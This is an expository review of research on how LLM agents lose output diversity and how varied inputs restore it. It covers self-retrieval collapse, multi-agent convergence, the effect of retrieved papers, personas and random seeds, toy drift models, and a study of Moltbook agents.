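An agent that searches the web may find pages that another model wrote, or pages based on its own earlier answers. Druck and Smith (2026), who work for the marketing company Graphite, simulated the second situation in *RAG Collapse*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from text that a search has retrieved.) They had a model answer a question ten times from a set of web pages and expand one of the answers into an article. They then replaced one of the pages with the article and repeated the process for 20 rounds.

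The researchers counted the answers to a question such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" as collapsed when all ten named exactly the same people or things. With GPT-5.2 Chat, about 3 percent of such questions were collapsed at the start, 22.8 percent after a single replacement, and 88 percent by the end. In a more realistic version, where the articles joined a pool and competed with the original pages in a search, 77 percent of the questions still collapsed. Across all 1,528 simulations, which also used Gemini and Claude models, 79.6 percent ended in collapse. Answers stayed varied when the researchers added no articles.

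When Druck and Smith repeated the Twitch simulation nine times, a different list of streamers survived each time. This is the pattern of self-conditioning, except that here the agent's output returns to it indirectly. The agent finds the article through a search, as it would an outside source, but the article's content is the agent's own past output, and deleting the agent's memory would not remove it.

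The models cited 38.9 percent of the articles based on their own answers, 9.4 percent of the other pages that a detector classified as AI-written, and 7.4 percent of the human-written ones. The articles answered the question more directly than most web pages, which explains part of the difference. But among sources with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the models cited 38.2 percent of the articles based on their own answers and 13.3 percent of the other sources. The cause could be the articles' familiar style or content. Each article came from an answer to the same question, so it agreed with what the model was likely to write.

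Druck and Smith did not test whether one model favours another model's answers. They cite a simulation by Wang, Horiguchi and colleagues, *LLM Web Dynamics* (2025), in which different models that shared a database became more alike over time. Even if an agent doesn't favour pages written by other models, those pages can narrow what it reads, since models' answers contain fewer different claims than ordinary search results do. An agent that reads ten restatements of one model's answer learns little more than it would from reading one.

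By the same detector's estimate, AI-written pages made up 38.9 percent of the sources that ChatGPT cited for Druck and Smith's questions in January 2026 and 42.7 percent in June. Ranking can increase their share further. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) filled 67 percent of a pool with AI-written pages made to rank well, and over 80 percent of the search results were AI-written. The answers remained about as accurate, so an evaluator who checked only for mistakes would have missed the change.

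### Agents that read each other's work

Agents in a team often take each other's messages as input. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) studied this in *The Interaction Tax*, using optimisation problems whose solutions a program can score. In their controlled experiment, team members worked separately, and a team used either one model for every member or a mix of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team's answer was either the best-scoring proposal or a synthesis that a model wrote from all of them. They ran each of the four combinations ten times on each of three problems, for a total of 120 runs. Mixed teams scored an estimated 0.188 higher than single-model teams on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95 percent interval of 0.073 to 0.299. Using a synthesis instead of the best proposal made almost no difference to the score.

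The 0.188 gain is in the quality of solutions, not their variety, and it depends on one of the three problems. Without the Erdős overlap problem, which asks for a function that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of itself, the estimate falls to 0.014, with an interval of −0.109 to 0.139. GPT-4o gave the same constant function in every run on that problem, and that function scored far better than the other two models' solutions usually did. The mixed teams therefore seem to have gained mostly from including a model that repeated one good solution.

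Ann and colleagues then compared models that collaborated in several ways against the same models working independently. The table shows the average change in score over eight problems.

| How the agents work together | One model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Each revises the previous agent's solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| One solves, one reviews, one refines | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Agents debate their solutions | +0.012 | −0.078 |
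| Agents propose separately, then a model synthesises | +0.012 | +0.016 |

They call the loss in mixed teams the interaction tax. They attribute it to agents reading each other's full solutions, converging within one round, and losing the differences that made the team useful. As evidence, they report that the average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 before interaction to 0.229 after it.

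Their supplementary data don't support that use of the figures. The 0.315 is the distance between proposals that different models wrote without seeing each other's work, and the 0.229 is the distance after a model synthesised such proposals. In debates, where agents did respond to each other, the distance was 0.312. The drop therefore shows that synthesis reduces variety, which makes sense because the synthesising model copied the best proposal at least 80 percent of the time on five of seven problems. The evidence that reading full solutions makes agents converge is weaker. It consists mainly of the lower scores in the table and individual runs, such as debates on the Erdős problem that improved while agents exchanged critiques and got worse once they read whole solutions.

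In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had small groups of agents, usually three copies of DeepSeek-V3, discuss a research topic and write a joint proposal. For each of 20 topics, 50 separate groups did this under each set of conditions, and the researchers measured the variety of the 50 proposals with the Vendi Score. They attribute low scores to structural coupling, by which they mean that interaction makes the agents' ideas more alike and reduces how much the agents explore.

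Groups with a leader who assigned directions scored 2.29, while groups of equals scored 3.09, and a gap remained at all three temperatures tested. In about 61 percent of the sessions with a leader, agents opened their turns with phrases such as "Building on", and fewer than 1 percent contained open disagreement. The leader's opening message had become a shared input for the others to elaborate. However, the ranking reversed when Chen and colleagues pooled the proposals from all topics into one score, with groups with a leader at 6.93 and groups of equals at 5.57.

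Adding more copies of the same model raised the average score only a little, from 3.09 with three agents to 3.32 with seven. In groups whose agents played first-year PhD students, replacing three copies of one model with three different models raised the average score from 2.75 to 3.40.

In Chen and colleagues' controlled comparison, groups whose agents saw the whole discussion from the start scored 3.13, and groups whose agents began by writing blind scored 2.67. The order was the same with GPT-5.1, at 2.82 and 2.53. These results count against the paper's conclusion that agents should write separately before they talk. One possible reason is that the score compares groups with each other. Agents that write alone may all begin with the model's default ideas, which gives every group the same starting material, whereas in an open discussion chance remarks can take each group in a different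 direction. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would mean that independence within a group and variety between groups are separate goals.

### Comparing what agents read with what they write

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that ideas from different models and agent software were more similar to each other than human-written papers in the same research area were. The models' training could explain this, as could the papers the agents read, so the similarity alone doesn't show that shared reading is the cause.

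To tell these apart, an evaluator needs a log of each agent's queries, the results that came back, the pages it opened and the messages it received from other agents. The overlap between the sources of two agents, A and B, is the number of pages that both read divided by the number that at least one of them read:

```
overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|
```

If two agents each read ten pages and six were the same, they share 6 of 14 distinct pages, an overlap of 0.43. The same formula works for the ideas in their outputs, once someone has labelled them. The overlap between one agent's reading in different weeks shows whether its inputs are narrow, while the overlap between agents shows whether they share inputs. *SeekerGym* (2026) scores each query as 1 minus its highest cosine similarity to any earlier query, so a score near 0 means that the agent is repeating a search.

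If the outputs are alike, the log can show where the sameness enters:

| Queries | Pages read | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | The assignment, or how the agent writes queries |
| Different | Similar | The search tool, or too small a collection of documents |
| Different | Different | The model, its memory, or pages that repeat the same claims |

The evaluator should then compare many pairs of agents with the same model and assignment. Suppose pairs with a source overlap of 0.43 have an idea overlap of 0.50, and pairs with a source overlap of 0.05 have an idea overlap of 0.45. Shared reading would then explain little of the similarity between the agents' ideas. If the second group's idea overlap were 0.10 instead, shared reading would be a likely cause.

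Counting shared web addresses can understate the overlap, because two sites may carry the same press release or restate the same chatbot's answer. Comparing the claims on the pages, as Wright and colleagues did, avoids this but takes more work. High overlap can also be an effect of similar outputs, since two agents fixated on the same subject will search for it and find the same pages. To find out whether the overlap or the similarity came first, an evaluator has to change what an agent reads without changing its model or memory.

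## Does different source material produce different output?

The effect of source material is easiest to isolate in single generations, where a model reads something, answers once and starts afresh the next time, so its past output can't influence the next answer.

### Eight papers at a time

Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, had ten models write 45,000 research ideas on 15 machine learning topics. For each idea, the model read either the titles and abstracts of eight papers or just the name of the topic. It then wrote a title, motivation, core idea, approach and plan for testing the idea.

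The researchers chose the papers from a pool of 24,836 in five ways:

| Method | How it chose eight papers |
|---|---|
| Similarity | At random from the 100 papers closest in meaning to the topic |
| Citations | At random from the 100 most cited papers on the topic |
| Shared concepts | From papers similar to the topic, papers that mention related methods or datasets, and papers often cited alongside these |
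| Core paper | One paper and up to seven of its references |
| Citation chain | Two short chains of papers that cite one another |

Each method produced ten sets of papers per topic, and each model wrote five ideas from each set. The average embedding distance among the five ideas from one set measures within-input diversity. The average distance among all 50 ideas also includes variety from changing the papers. The main comparison used four models from 2025 and papers from 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the papers in training.

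Ideas from the same eight papers were 5.6 to 17.9 percent less diverse than ideas written without any papers. When the researchers pooled the ideas from all ten sets, four of the five methods produced 10.2 to 18.1 percent more diversity than using no papers, while the fifth, the citation chain, produced 0.8 percent less.

Reading made the models' ideas more alike when the papers stayed the same, and usually more varied when the papers changed. The citation chain probably did worst because its sets of papers were so similar. The average distance between its sets was 0.046, compared with 0.066 to 0.115 for the other methods. Greater distance between sets also correlated with more diverse ideas, at 0.50 after adjusting for topic and method.

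The averages don't show how much the results differed between topics. All five methods made the pooled ideas more diverse in reinforcement learning but less diverse in applications to science and cognition.

Some of the measured gain may also come from adding new technical terms to the same standard plan, since embedding distance is very sensitive to changes of subject. The pattern held for each part of the ideas separately, from title to testing plan, but borrowed terms could affect every part.

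### Tracing an idea to its papers

Wang and colleagues also estimated which of the eight papers had shaped each idea. They removed one paper from the context and ran the model over the finished idea again, token by token. At each token, they compared the model's probabilities for what comes next with and without the paper. The score for paper k is the average difference over the tokens in one part of the idea:

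```
A_k = average over tokens j of JS( π_j , π_j without paper k )
```

Here π_j is the model's probability distribution at token j. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. Each paper's share is its score divided by the total for all eight papers, and the paper with the largest share is the leading paper for that part.

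In one example, Gemma 4 proposed finding and blocking the internal pathways that lead to harmful text in a language model that generates text by diffusion, a technique better known from image generators. A paper on blocking such pathways had 67.6 percent of the attribution for the core idea, and a paper on diffusion models for text had 52.4 percent of the attribution for the motivation. Gemma 4 wrote five ideas from this set of papers, and the paper on blocking pathways had the largest share of the attribution for the core idea in four of them.

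This concentration was typical. In 79.3 percent of ideas, one or two papers led all four scored parts (motivation, core idea, approach and testing plan), and in 39.5 percent a single paper led all of them. The eight papers in the context also gave the model far fewer than eight different starting points. Two ideas from the same set had the same leading paper for a given part about 40 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent if each idea had drawn on one of the eight at random.

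The researchers then generated groups of 20 ideas, each group from one set of papers. Groups that drew their core ideas from more varied papers were more diverse, with a correlation of 0.70. The correlation doesn't show that varied sources caused the diversity, because a model that writes varied ideas for some other reason would also draw on different papers. Nobody has yet tested whether steering a model towards a neglected paper would make its ideas more varied.

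The attribution method can also miss an influence. If two papers make the same point, removing either one may change little, because the other is still there. The scores agreed only moderately with people's judgments of which papers mattered (a correlation of 0.45), though the people agreed with one another even less (0.36).

### Newer models gain less on average

Wang and colleagues gave the same papers to the 2025 models and their 2026 successors. Averaged over the five methods, reading papers raised the pooled diversity of the 2025 models' ideas by 0.015 but lowered it by 0.015 for the 2026 models. Most of this change came from the ideas written without papers, which were 0.027 more diverse for the 2026 models, while the diversity of ideas written with papers hardly changed.

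The decline was largest in the GLM and Qwen models, while Nemotron had a slight increase. All eight models were open-weight (anyone can download them) and had about 30 billion parameters. Three commercial models had different results. The table shows their average distances for papers chosen with the core-paper method.

| Model | No papers | Same eight papers | All sets pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
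| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.273 | 0.215 | 0.342 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.314 | 0.239 | 0.391 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.347 | 0.266 | 0.371 |

Changing the papers still raised pooled diversity by about 25 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini, and by 7 percent for Claude. Claude was the most varied of the three without papers and gained the least from them. This fits the trend in the open models, but three models are too few to establish a rule.

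The yearly averages may also understate what varied papers add. For all three commercial models, ideas pooled from the shared-concepts method's ten sets were hardly more diverse than ideas from a single set (0.224 versus 0.223 for GPT-5.6 Luna). This would happen if the ten sets contained nearly the same papers. If the yearly comparison also used those sets, they would have lowered the average in both years, so they would not explain why it fell between them.

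Varying the papers was still necessary when the 2026 open models reasoned before answering. With reasoning, ideas from the same papers were 17.1 to 24.5 percent less diverse than ideas without papers. Pooling the sets still increased diversity by 2.5 to 5.9 percent with four of the methods, measured only on titles and core ideas.

### Personas and problems for product ideas

Finding and reading papers takes time and computing power, so researchers have also tried inputs that require less of both. *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026) sorts them by how much they specify about the output. Random words and strings change the prompt but specify nothing about the output, while other inputs steer its style and content.

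This distinction made a clear difference in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026). Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o for new products for college students, priced under $50, and measured diversity as the average embedding distance between ideas.

| What the researchers added to the prompt | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts | 0.757 |
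| A problem taken from a student's own product idea | 0.739 |
| Random design constraints, such as folding flat to fit in an envelope | 0.735 |
| Random Shakespeare sonnets | 0.686 |
| Nothing | 0.679 |

Ideas from students scored 0.773. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.009, so the sonnets may have made no difference. A sonnet contains far more words than a persona, but few of them suggest a product. Stranger personas, including Martians, pushed the ideas further from what students had proposed, but the ideas still formed clusters and were not reliably more varied.

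With a problem framing, the model received a student's idea and had to solve the same problem in another way. Much of the variety therefore came from the students' choice of problems.

An earlier part of the study found that potential customers were more willing to buy GPT-4's products than the students'. The comparison of inputs measured only diversity, so it doesn't show whether the ideas from personas and constraints were equally appealing.

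In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) looked more closely at what a persona changes. They asked GPT-4o for ten fitness product ideas in each of 99 separate sessions, and 99 people did the same task. They then had a model label each idea by kind of fitness, psychological need and product form, instead of using embeddings. The labels allowed 810 possible combinations.

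| Who generated the ideas | Different combinations in 990 ideas |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with no persona | 89 |
| GPT-4o with personas of creative fitness entrepreneurs | 164 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary personas | 208 |
| People | 208 |

The ordinary personas were a random sample from a large public collection and included a retired politician and an ink chemist. Their advantage over the entrepreneurs was already present in the first idea of each session. Famous fitness founders have a lot in common, so their personas probably lead the model to similar products.

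Within a session, however, an ordinary persona narrowed the ideas. Each new idea added an average of 0.88 categories that the session had not yet covered, compared with 1.02 without a persona. A persona that stays in the context makes the ideas in one session more alike, but changing it from session to session makes the whole collection more varied. Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off with papers.

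Deng and colleagues reduced the narrowing by asking for ten short titles, then a revision to make them more distinct, and then full descriptions. With ordinary personas, 83 sessions of this kind covered 240 combinations, compared with 196 for 83 people. The researchers did not establish how these gains relate to usefulness and feasibility.

They also repeated the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a narrower range than GPT-4o when neither had a persona. Sol's first ideas from ten sessions covered 4.22 categories on average, compared with 8.71 for GPT-4o. Ten identical ideas would have covered 3. The finding that newer models are more varied without papers came from open models made by other companies, so Sol's result doesn't necessarily contradict it. GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same generation as Sol, was the least varied of the three commercial models without papers. Newer models therefore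 differ in whether they need varied inputs.

### Random words and random strings

Random words take almost no effort to produce. Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, put an unrelated word or sentence in front of requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors". They sent each of 100 requests 100 times. The table shows the results for requests that didn't ask for the most popular or largest examples. The effective number of answers is calculated from the average entropy.

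| Model | Different answers, no word → random word | Effective number, no word → random word |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 → 35 | 14.4 → 17.9 |
| Mistral Large | 21 → 26 | 15.2 → 16.9 |
| Nova Pro | 31 → 33 | 17.5 → 19.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 → 18 | 12.6 → 12.9 |

Every list has ten entries, so the minimum is 10. The random word nearly doubled the number of different answers from Gemma, the smallest model, but the effective number rose much less because most of the new answers were rare. Claude's answers barely changed. Ten random words worked no better than one for Gemma, the only model tested with more than one.

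Agrawal and Goyal noticed no irrelevant answers but did not measure accuracy. Some requests, such as "Name 10 largest African countries by area", have only one correct list, so any variety in the countries named is an error. On requests for the largest, most popular or best-known examples, Gemma's number of different answers rose from 22 to 32, and some of that increase may have been mistakes.

A random string can have more effect on the output if the prompt explains how to use it. In *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025), the prompt tells the model to write a random string and then use it to choose an answer. One way is to add up the characters' numerical codes, divide by the number of options and use the remainder. The codes for "k7Qz" are 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. With three options numbered 0, 1 and 2, the remainder is 2, so the model picks the last one. The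 choice then depends much less on which option the model favours.

Misaki and Akiba tested this on NoveltyBench with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, drawing eight answers to each prompt. The ordinary prompt also asked for diverse answers.

| Method | Different answers out of 8 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.70 | 5.17 |
| Ordinary prompt, higher temperature | 5.57 | 6.03 |
| String Seed of Thought | 6.19 | 5.92 |

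The strings gave the most variety, and a higher temperature gave slightly better utility scores. Because these scores also rise with novelty, they show that quality held up overall, but not necessarily for every answer.

For most kinds of prompt, the model wrote a list of possible answers and used the string to pick one. For creative prompts, it more often wrote a template and filled in each part at random. In both cases, the possible answers came from the model. A string can help a model use more of the information it already has, but it can't add new information, such as the findings of a paper published last week. The method also needs a capable model, because models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often failed to carry out the steps correctly.

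### When removing context adds variety

Chu, Chen and Nakayama (2024), in *Exploring and Controlling Diversity in LLM-Agent Conversation*, seem to have found the opposite. They studied conversations between agents in a simulated town. Each agent's prompt contained basic facts about it, its memories, its previous conversations, its surroundings and the conversation so far. They ran each of 20 starting situations ten times with Llama 3 8B and measured how much the ten conversations differed.

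| Prompt | Average similarity | Distinct three-word phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.791 | 53.5% |
| Without basic facts | 0.806 | 51.3% |
| Without previous conversations | 0.802 | 53.8% |
| Without surroundings | 0.764 | 49.7% |
| Without memories | 0.736 | 63.6% |
| Only instructions and the current conversation | 0.511 | 80.0% |

Chu and colleagues conclude that every part of the prompt limits variety, but the table supports this most clearly for memory. Removing the basic facts made the conversations slightly more alike, and the two measures gave conflicting results for the surroundings. Even a single memory had a large effect. When the researchers started from the shortest prompt and put back only the memory that had received the most attention from the model, the share of distinct phrases fell from 80.0 to 59.5 percent.

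Adaptive Prompt Pruning measures how much attention each memory or fact in the prompt receives from the model. It then removes items, starting with those that receive the most, until they account for a share λ of the total attention, where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.85, the share of distinct phrases rose from 53.5 to 59.4 percent, and GPT-4's rating of the conversations rose from 4.1 to 4.5 out of 5. The gain is modest because the model's attention shifts to the items that remain. At λ = 0.6, the remaining items still received 81 percent of the original attention.

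The result agrees with those of Wang and colleagues once we separate the amount of context from its variety across runs. Chu and colleagues started all ten conversations in a comparison from the same memories and surroundings, so their experiment can't show what varied context would have added. Removing this shared context is like going from the same eight papers in every run to no papers, which also made ideas more diverse.

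A simple calculation shows how the two effects combine. When N ideas come from equal groups of m, and each group has its own reading, the share of all pairs that come from the same group is:

```
w = (m − 1) / (N − 1)
pooled distance = w × (distance within groups) + (1 − w) × (distance between groups)
```

Suppose the average distance between two ideas is 0.20 when they come from the same papers, 0.34 when they come from different papers, and 0.27 when they are written without papers. A model then writes 50 ideas.

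| Reading | Pooled distance |
|---|---|
| No papers | 0.27 |
| One set of papers for all 50 ideas | 0.20 |
| Two sets, 25 ideas from each | 0.27 |
| Five sets, 10 ideas from each | 0.31 |
| Ten sets, 5 ideas from each | 0.33 |

In this example, two sets of papers only offset the narrowing that reading causes, and five sets give most of the possible gain. An agent that reads the same feed every day matches the second row if the feed hardly changes. Real sets of papers overlap to different degrees, so the number of sets needed to break even will vary.

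The calculation doesn't determine how much to put in each set. Wang and colleagues always supplied eight papers, so they did not test whether two or three would have narrowed each group less. In their survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) cite a finding that better retrieval often makes output less diverse, because models rely too closely on the passages they receive. They also warn that this can pull ideas towards subjects the literature already covers well.

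### Costs of added context

Reading papers changed the quality of ideas less than their variety. On a scale from 1 to 10, the 2025 models' ideas averaged 5.83 without papers and between 5.72 and 5.91 with them. Papers raised the score for scientific significance from 7.05 to between 7.13 and 7.29, but lowered the feasibility score from 6.06 to between 5.47 and 5.84.

The average effect of reading papers on idea quality rose from −0.17 for the 2025 models to +0.08 for their successors. The improvement was relative, because ideas written with papers also scored lower in 2026, but by less than those written without them.

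These scores are uncertain because they came from an AI judge. Its quality ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 with the average ratings that three doctoral students gave to 20 ideas. Three different AI judges also agreed poorly about overall quality. Small differences between methods therefore mean little, though feasibility fell with all five.

More variety also did not make individual ideas more original. A judge searched the web for earlier work and gave ideas from all five methods similar novelty scores. A model can cover more subjects and still propose work that researchers have already done in each one.

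The order of the material also matters. Wang and colleagues shuffled the same eight papers and found that whichever came first received between 21.7 and 34.5 percent of the attribution, depending on the model. An equal share would be 12.5 percent, and no other position received more than 16.4 percent. Longer abstracts also received more attribution. If an agent's search tool always puts the same kind of page at the top, adding pages further down may change the output less than you would expect from how many are added. Shuffling the results would at least put different pages first.

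Chu and colleagues found a more damaging effect when they reversed the order of the prompt, putting the current conversation first and the basic facts last. The share of distinct phrases fell from 53.5 to 19.1 percent, and the agents began to repeat the same exchange. This happened with a small model, but it shows that rearranging a prompt can cause repetition even when its content stays the same.

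Removing context can also lead an agent to contradict what it can no longer see. Chu and colleagues had the model compare each new line with the items they had removed and choose another line if the two seriously conflicted. This reduced the contradictions and kept most of the added variety, but it requires extra computation for every line.

There is less evidence on whether irrelevant text distracts a model. Misaki and Akiba warn that their strings could distract a model from questions with a single correct answer. The sonnets barely increased the variety of product ideas, and nobody rated those ideas for quality. If an agent does both factual work and brainstorming, it is safer to add random material only to the prompts that call for variety.

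## Does the gain last in an agent that keeps running?

Kong and colleagues interrupted one of their closed loops with outside text, but it made little lasting difference. In 200-round conversations between copies of GPT-4-mini, the software added an unrelated passage to the prompts every 30 rounds. Across three runs, the conversations shifted when a passage arrived but otherwise stayed narrow. Their average embedding distance from the first ten rounds was 0.203.

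A regression estimated the gain over uninterrupted conversations at 0.052 (standard error 0.042), which gives a rough 95 percent interval of −0.03 to 0.13. This is consistent with no effect, but also with a fairly large one, since the whole distance was only about 0.2. Separate runs didn't become less alike, as the distance between them changed by −0.017 (standard error 0.032). The experiment is stronger evidence against a dramatic improvement than against a modest one.

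It also tested only one kind of input. The passages were unrelated to the conversation, appeared about six times per run, and were never written to memory by the software. Once a passage had dropped out of the prompt, it could influence the conversation only through the agents' own replies. We shouldn't expect occasional, unrelated passages to change a conversation for long. The result may not apply to an agent that reads relevant articles every day and keeps notes on them, and Kong and colleagues leave the effect of human input and outside data to future research. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) proposes a remedy much like the one they tried, regularly adding a small share of real-world data to the agents' conversation, but says only that it may help.

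### A single push and a steady supply

Kong and colleagues compare their agents to a piano string that vibrates briefly after a hammer strikes it and then comes to rest. In this picture, the further a conversation strays from its usual range, the harder something pulls it back. A toy model puts the idea in one line:

```
d_(t+1) = 0.8 d_t + u_t
```

Here d_t is how far the agent's output at step t lies from its usual subject, in either direction, and u_t is the push from new material. A fifth of the distance disappears at every step. This is only an illustration. The 0.8 is arbitrary, since nobody has fitted it to a real agent, and real output can move in many directions, not just along a line.

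Suppose the agent gets a single push of size 1, and 80 percent of the effect remains after each step. After ten steps, 0.11 is left, and after 30 steps, about 0.001. If a push comes every 30 steps, the agent is almost back where it started before the next one arrives. An evaluator who averages the output over ten-step stretches would get 0.45, 0.05 and 0.005, so the last two stretches would show almost no effect.

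Now suppose the same push, u, comes at every step. The distance, d, grows until the fifth of it that disappears at each step equals the push, so 0.2d = u, or d = 5u. The agent has then moved to a new subject and stays there, as repetitive as before. For example, a radio host that reads nothing but cricket scores would drop its old catchphrase and start repeating itself about cricket.

Input that keeps changing has a different effect. If the pushes are independent of one another, with an average of 0 and a variance of s², the variance V of the output settles where each step adds as much as it removes:

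```
V = 0.64 V + s²,     so     V = s² / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 2.8 s²
```

The agent keeps drifting back towards its usual subject, but new material moves it away again, so its subjects stay varied for as long as new material keeps arriving.

| Input | Where the output is centred | Lasting spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| One push of size 1 | Back near 0 within 30 steps | 0 |
| A push of 1 at every step | 5 | 0 |
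| A push of +1 or −1, chosen at random, at every step | 0 | 1.67 |

Spacing the random pushes 30 steps apart would cut the average variance to one-thirtieth. In this model, occasional pushes could therefore fail completely while a steady, varied supply worked, even with the same pull on the agent.

Distance from the start, the measure that Kong and colleagues used, would rate the constant push above the varied supply.

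The size of u_t depends on how the agent responds to a text, not on the text's length. A long passage that the agent ignores gives almost no push, which is one reason to expect relevant material to help more than random paragraphs. The model has only one resting place, so it can't represent a conversation that moves to a new subject and stays there.

### Material that stays in memory

Conversations can do that if the new material remains in the context. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) had GPT-4o-mini continue its own text for 30 steps, inserted a passage at one step, and grouped the output into clusters of similar text. The software kept only the latest 12,000 characters in one version and the full text in the other.

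When the software discarded older text, about 36 percent of the runs that received a 400-token passage left their original cluster and were still outside it at the end. When the software kept the full history, the share was about 50 percent at that length and between 75 and 80 percent once the passage reached 1,500 tokens. The share remained high when Kaplanski ran the loops for another 50 steps.

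The passage's content also mattered. Among passages of 1,500 tokens or more, a series of different texts permanently moved the loop in 74 to 79 percent of runs, compared with 54 to 58 percent for one text repeated to the same length. Kaplanski suggests that a loop recovers more easily from repeated text.

These were short loops with a small, older model, and chance alone affects where they end up. Two runs from the same prompt, with nothing inserted, ended in different clusters about 35 percent of the time. A loop can also leave a cluster without becoming more varied, by dropping one subject and settling on another, as the toy agent did with the constant push. This similarity makes sense because text that stays in the context is a constant input that the model reads again at every step.

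An agent can therefore keep its reading for too short or too long a time. If the software discards an article at once, the article may stop influencing the agent within a few steps. If the same few articles stay in the context for weeks, they become another fixed part of the prompt, like the shared memories that made the simulated conversations in Chu and colleagues' study more alike.

### Agents on Moltbook

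Moltbook is closer to the case that matters in practice. Each agent on the network has a human owner who writes its instructions, chooses its sources and can change either at any time, so some agents receive relevant material for months. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* drew on 13.5 million posts and comments from the network's launch in January 2026 to mid-June. Most accounts wrote a few posts and stopped. The researchers focused on 30,076 agents that wrote at least ten posts or comments on a regular schedule.

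Among agents active for at least eight weeks, the average distance between two posts or comments by the same agent in the same week was 0.49, compared with 0.79 for Reddit users active for as long. Two unrelated posts by different Reddit users are about 0.89 apart, so one person's posts within a week vary nearly as much as posts by strangers. No agent had a week as varied as the median week for Reddit users.

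Even 0.49 is higher than typical. Across all 30,076 agents, the median in an agent's first week was 0.17, and agents that lasted longer tended to be more varied from the start.

The agents' output also narrowed from week to week. Changes on the platform could explain this, so the researchers compared agents of different ages within the same week. Output was less varied by 0.010 for each additional week of age, which suggests that ageing was the cause. But four weeks of decline come to only about 0.04, compared with a gap of 0.30 between agents and people, so most of the gap was there from the start. Of the 2,612 agents with at least four weeks of data, 65 percent had a downward trend.

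Some agents did much better than others. Each week, the researchers ranked every agent on how varied its own output was and how much it differed from what other agents were writing. Based on median weekly rank, 3,818 agents (12.7 percent) were in the top fifth on both measures. For most of these, there is too little data to tell whether variety lasts, because the typical agent in the sample appears for only one week. Of the 365 tracked for at least four weeks, 294 had no significant fall in rank on either measure.

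That number is less impressive than it looks. A few weeks of data rarely show any significant trend, and only 13 percent of all agents with at least four weeks of data had a significant decline in the variety of their output. An agent can also keep its rank while its output becomes less varied, as long as other agents' output does too.

Two other checks are more convincing. The researchers picked the 50 best agents using only odd-numbered weeks, then scored them on the even-numbered ones. On the weaker of the two measures, these agents had a median rank at the 87th percentile, whereas luck would have put them near the 50th. They also found 61 agents that were in the top quarter on both measures in every week of their record. When they shuffled the weekly ranks at random, they typically found one such agent. Some agents therefore stay more varied than others for weeks at a time.

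### What the owners supplied

To find out why, the researchers interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. In the interviews, two kinds of variety were associated with two kinds of material.

Owners whose agents produced varied output had given them broad material, a broad task or both. One had avoided setting a narrow task and talked with his agent at length about books, culture and his own life, which he called giving it "a library card". Another gave current events, history and philosophy to an agent that wrote about investment. Both agents ranked at about the 99th percentile for the variety of their own output, but only at the 55th and 59th for how much it differed from other agents' output.

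The agents that differed most from the rest had owners who gave them material few others would think of. An artist gave his agent theology, an invented religion and the biology of slugs. He advised, "Feed it something that is not about AI", because otherwise agents end up writing about agents for other agents. Another owner built his agent around the cost of food, which he knew about from volunteer work.

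The difference arises because any owner can have an agent read about markets, history and philosophy, and many do. This reading widens the range of topics one agent writes about, but it doesn't make its writing different from other agents', as with the imaginary agents A and B. For that, an agent needs material that the others lack.

The effect of broader reading is hard to separate from the effect of a broader task, though. When the owner who started with food costs noticed that his agent was always responding to the same things, he widened its subject to finance in general. This changed what the agent was supposed to write about as well as what it read, and an agent with a broader subject will score as more varied almost by definition.

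In the survey, owners reported which part of the setup they had changed most recently. The table compares the answers of owners whose agents' output was above and below the median for variety, leaving out the three owners who had never changed anything.

| Most recent change | More varied agents (33 owners) | Less varied agents (17 owners) |
|---|---|---|
| Model settings, tools or information sources | 39.4% | 5.9% |
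| Stored context, memory or reflection | 18.2% | 47.1% |

How often owners intervened made no clear difference to how varied their agents were. About 69 percent of owners with more varied agents made changes at least once a week, compared with 61 percent of the others. Awareness of the problem didn't distinguish the groups either, since owners in both often saw different agents making the same point. The type of change seems to matter more than its frequency, which would fit the idea that new material helps an agent more than further adjusting the old material.

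The first row is weak evidence, however. It rests on 13 owners in one group and one in the other. The question had six possible answers, and a difference this large on at least one of them could arise by chance up to about one time in ten. The relevant answer also combines information sources with model settings and tools, so an owner who switched to a newer model or raised the temperature would have ticked the same box as one who added a dozen newspapers.

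The result in the second row has more than one possible explanation. Changing an agent's memory may do little for variety, or owners may change the memory because the agent is already repeating itself.

### Why the owners' accounts don't settle it

Owners were not randomly assigned to supply broad or unusual material. In the survey, 69 percent of owners with more varied agents listed originality among the three qualities they judged the agent by, compared with 39 percent of other owners. Owners who care about originality may well give their agents wider reading, but they may also choose better models, set looser tasks and throw away dull drafts. Any of these could produce the same pattern.

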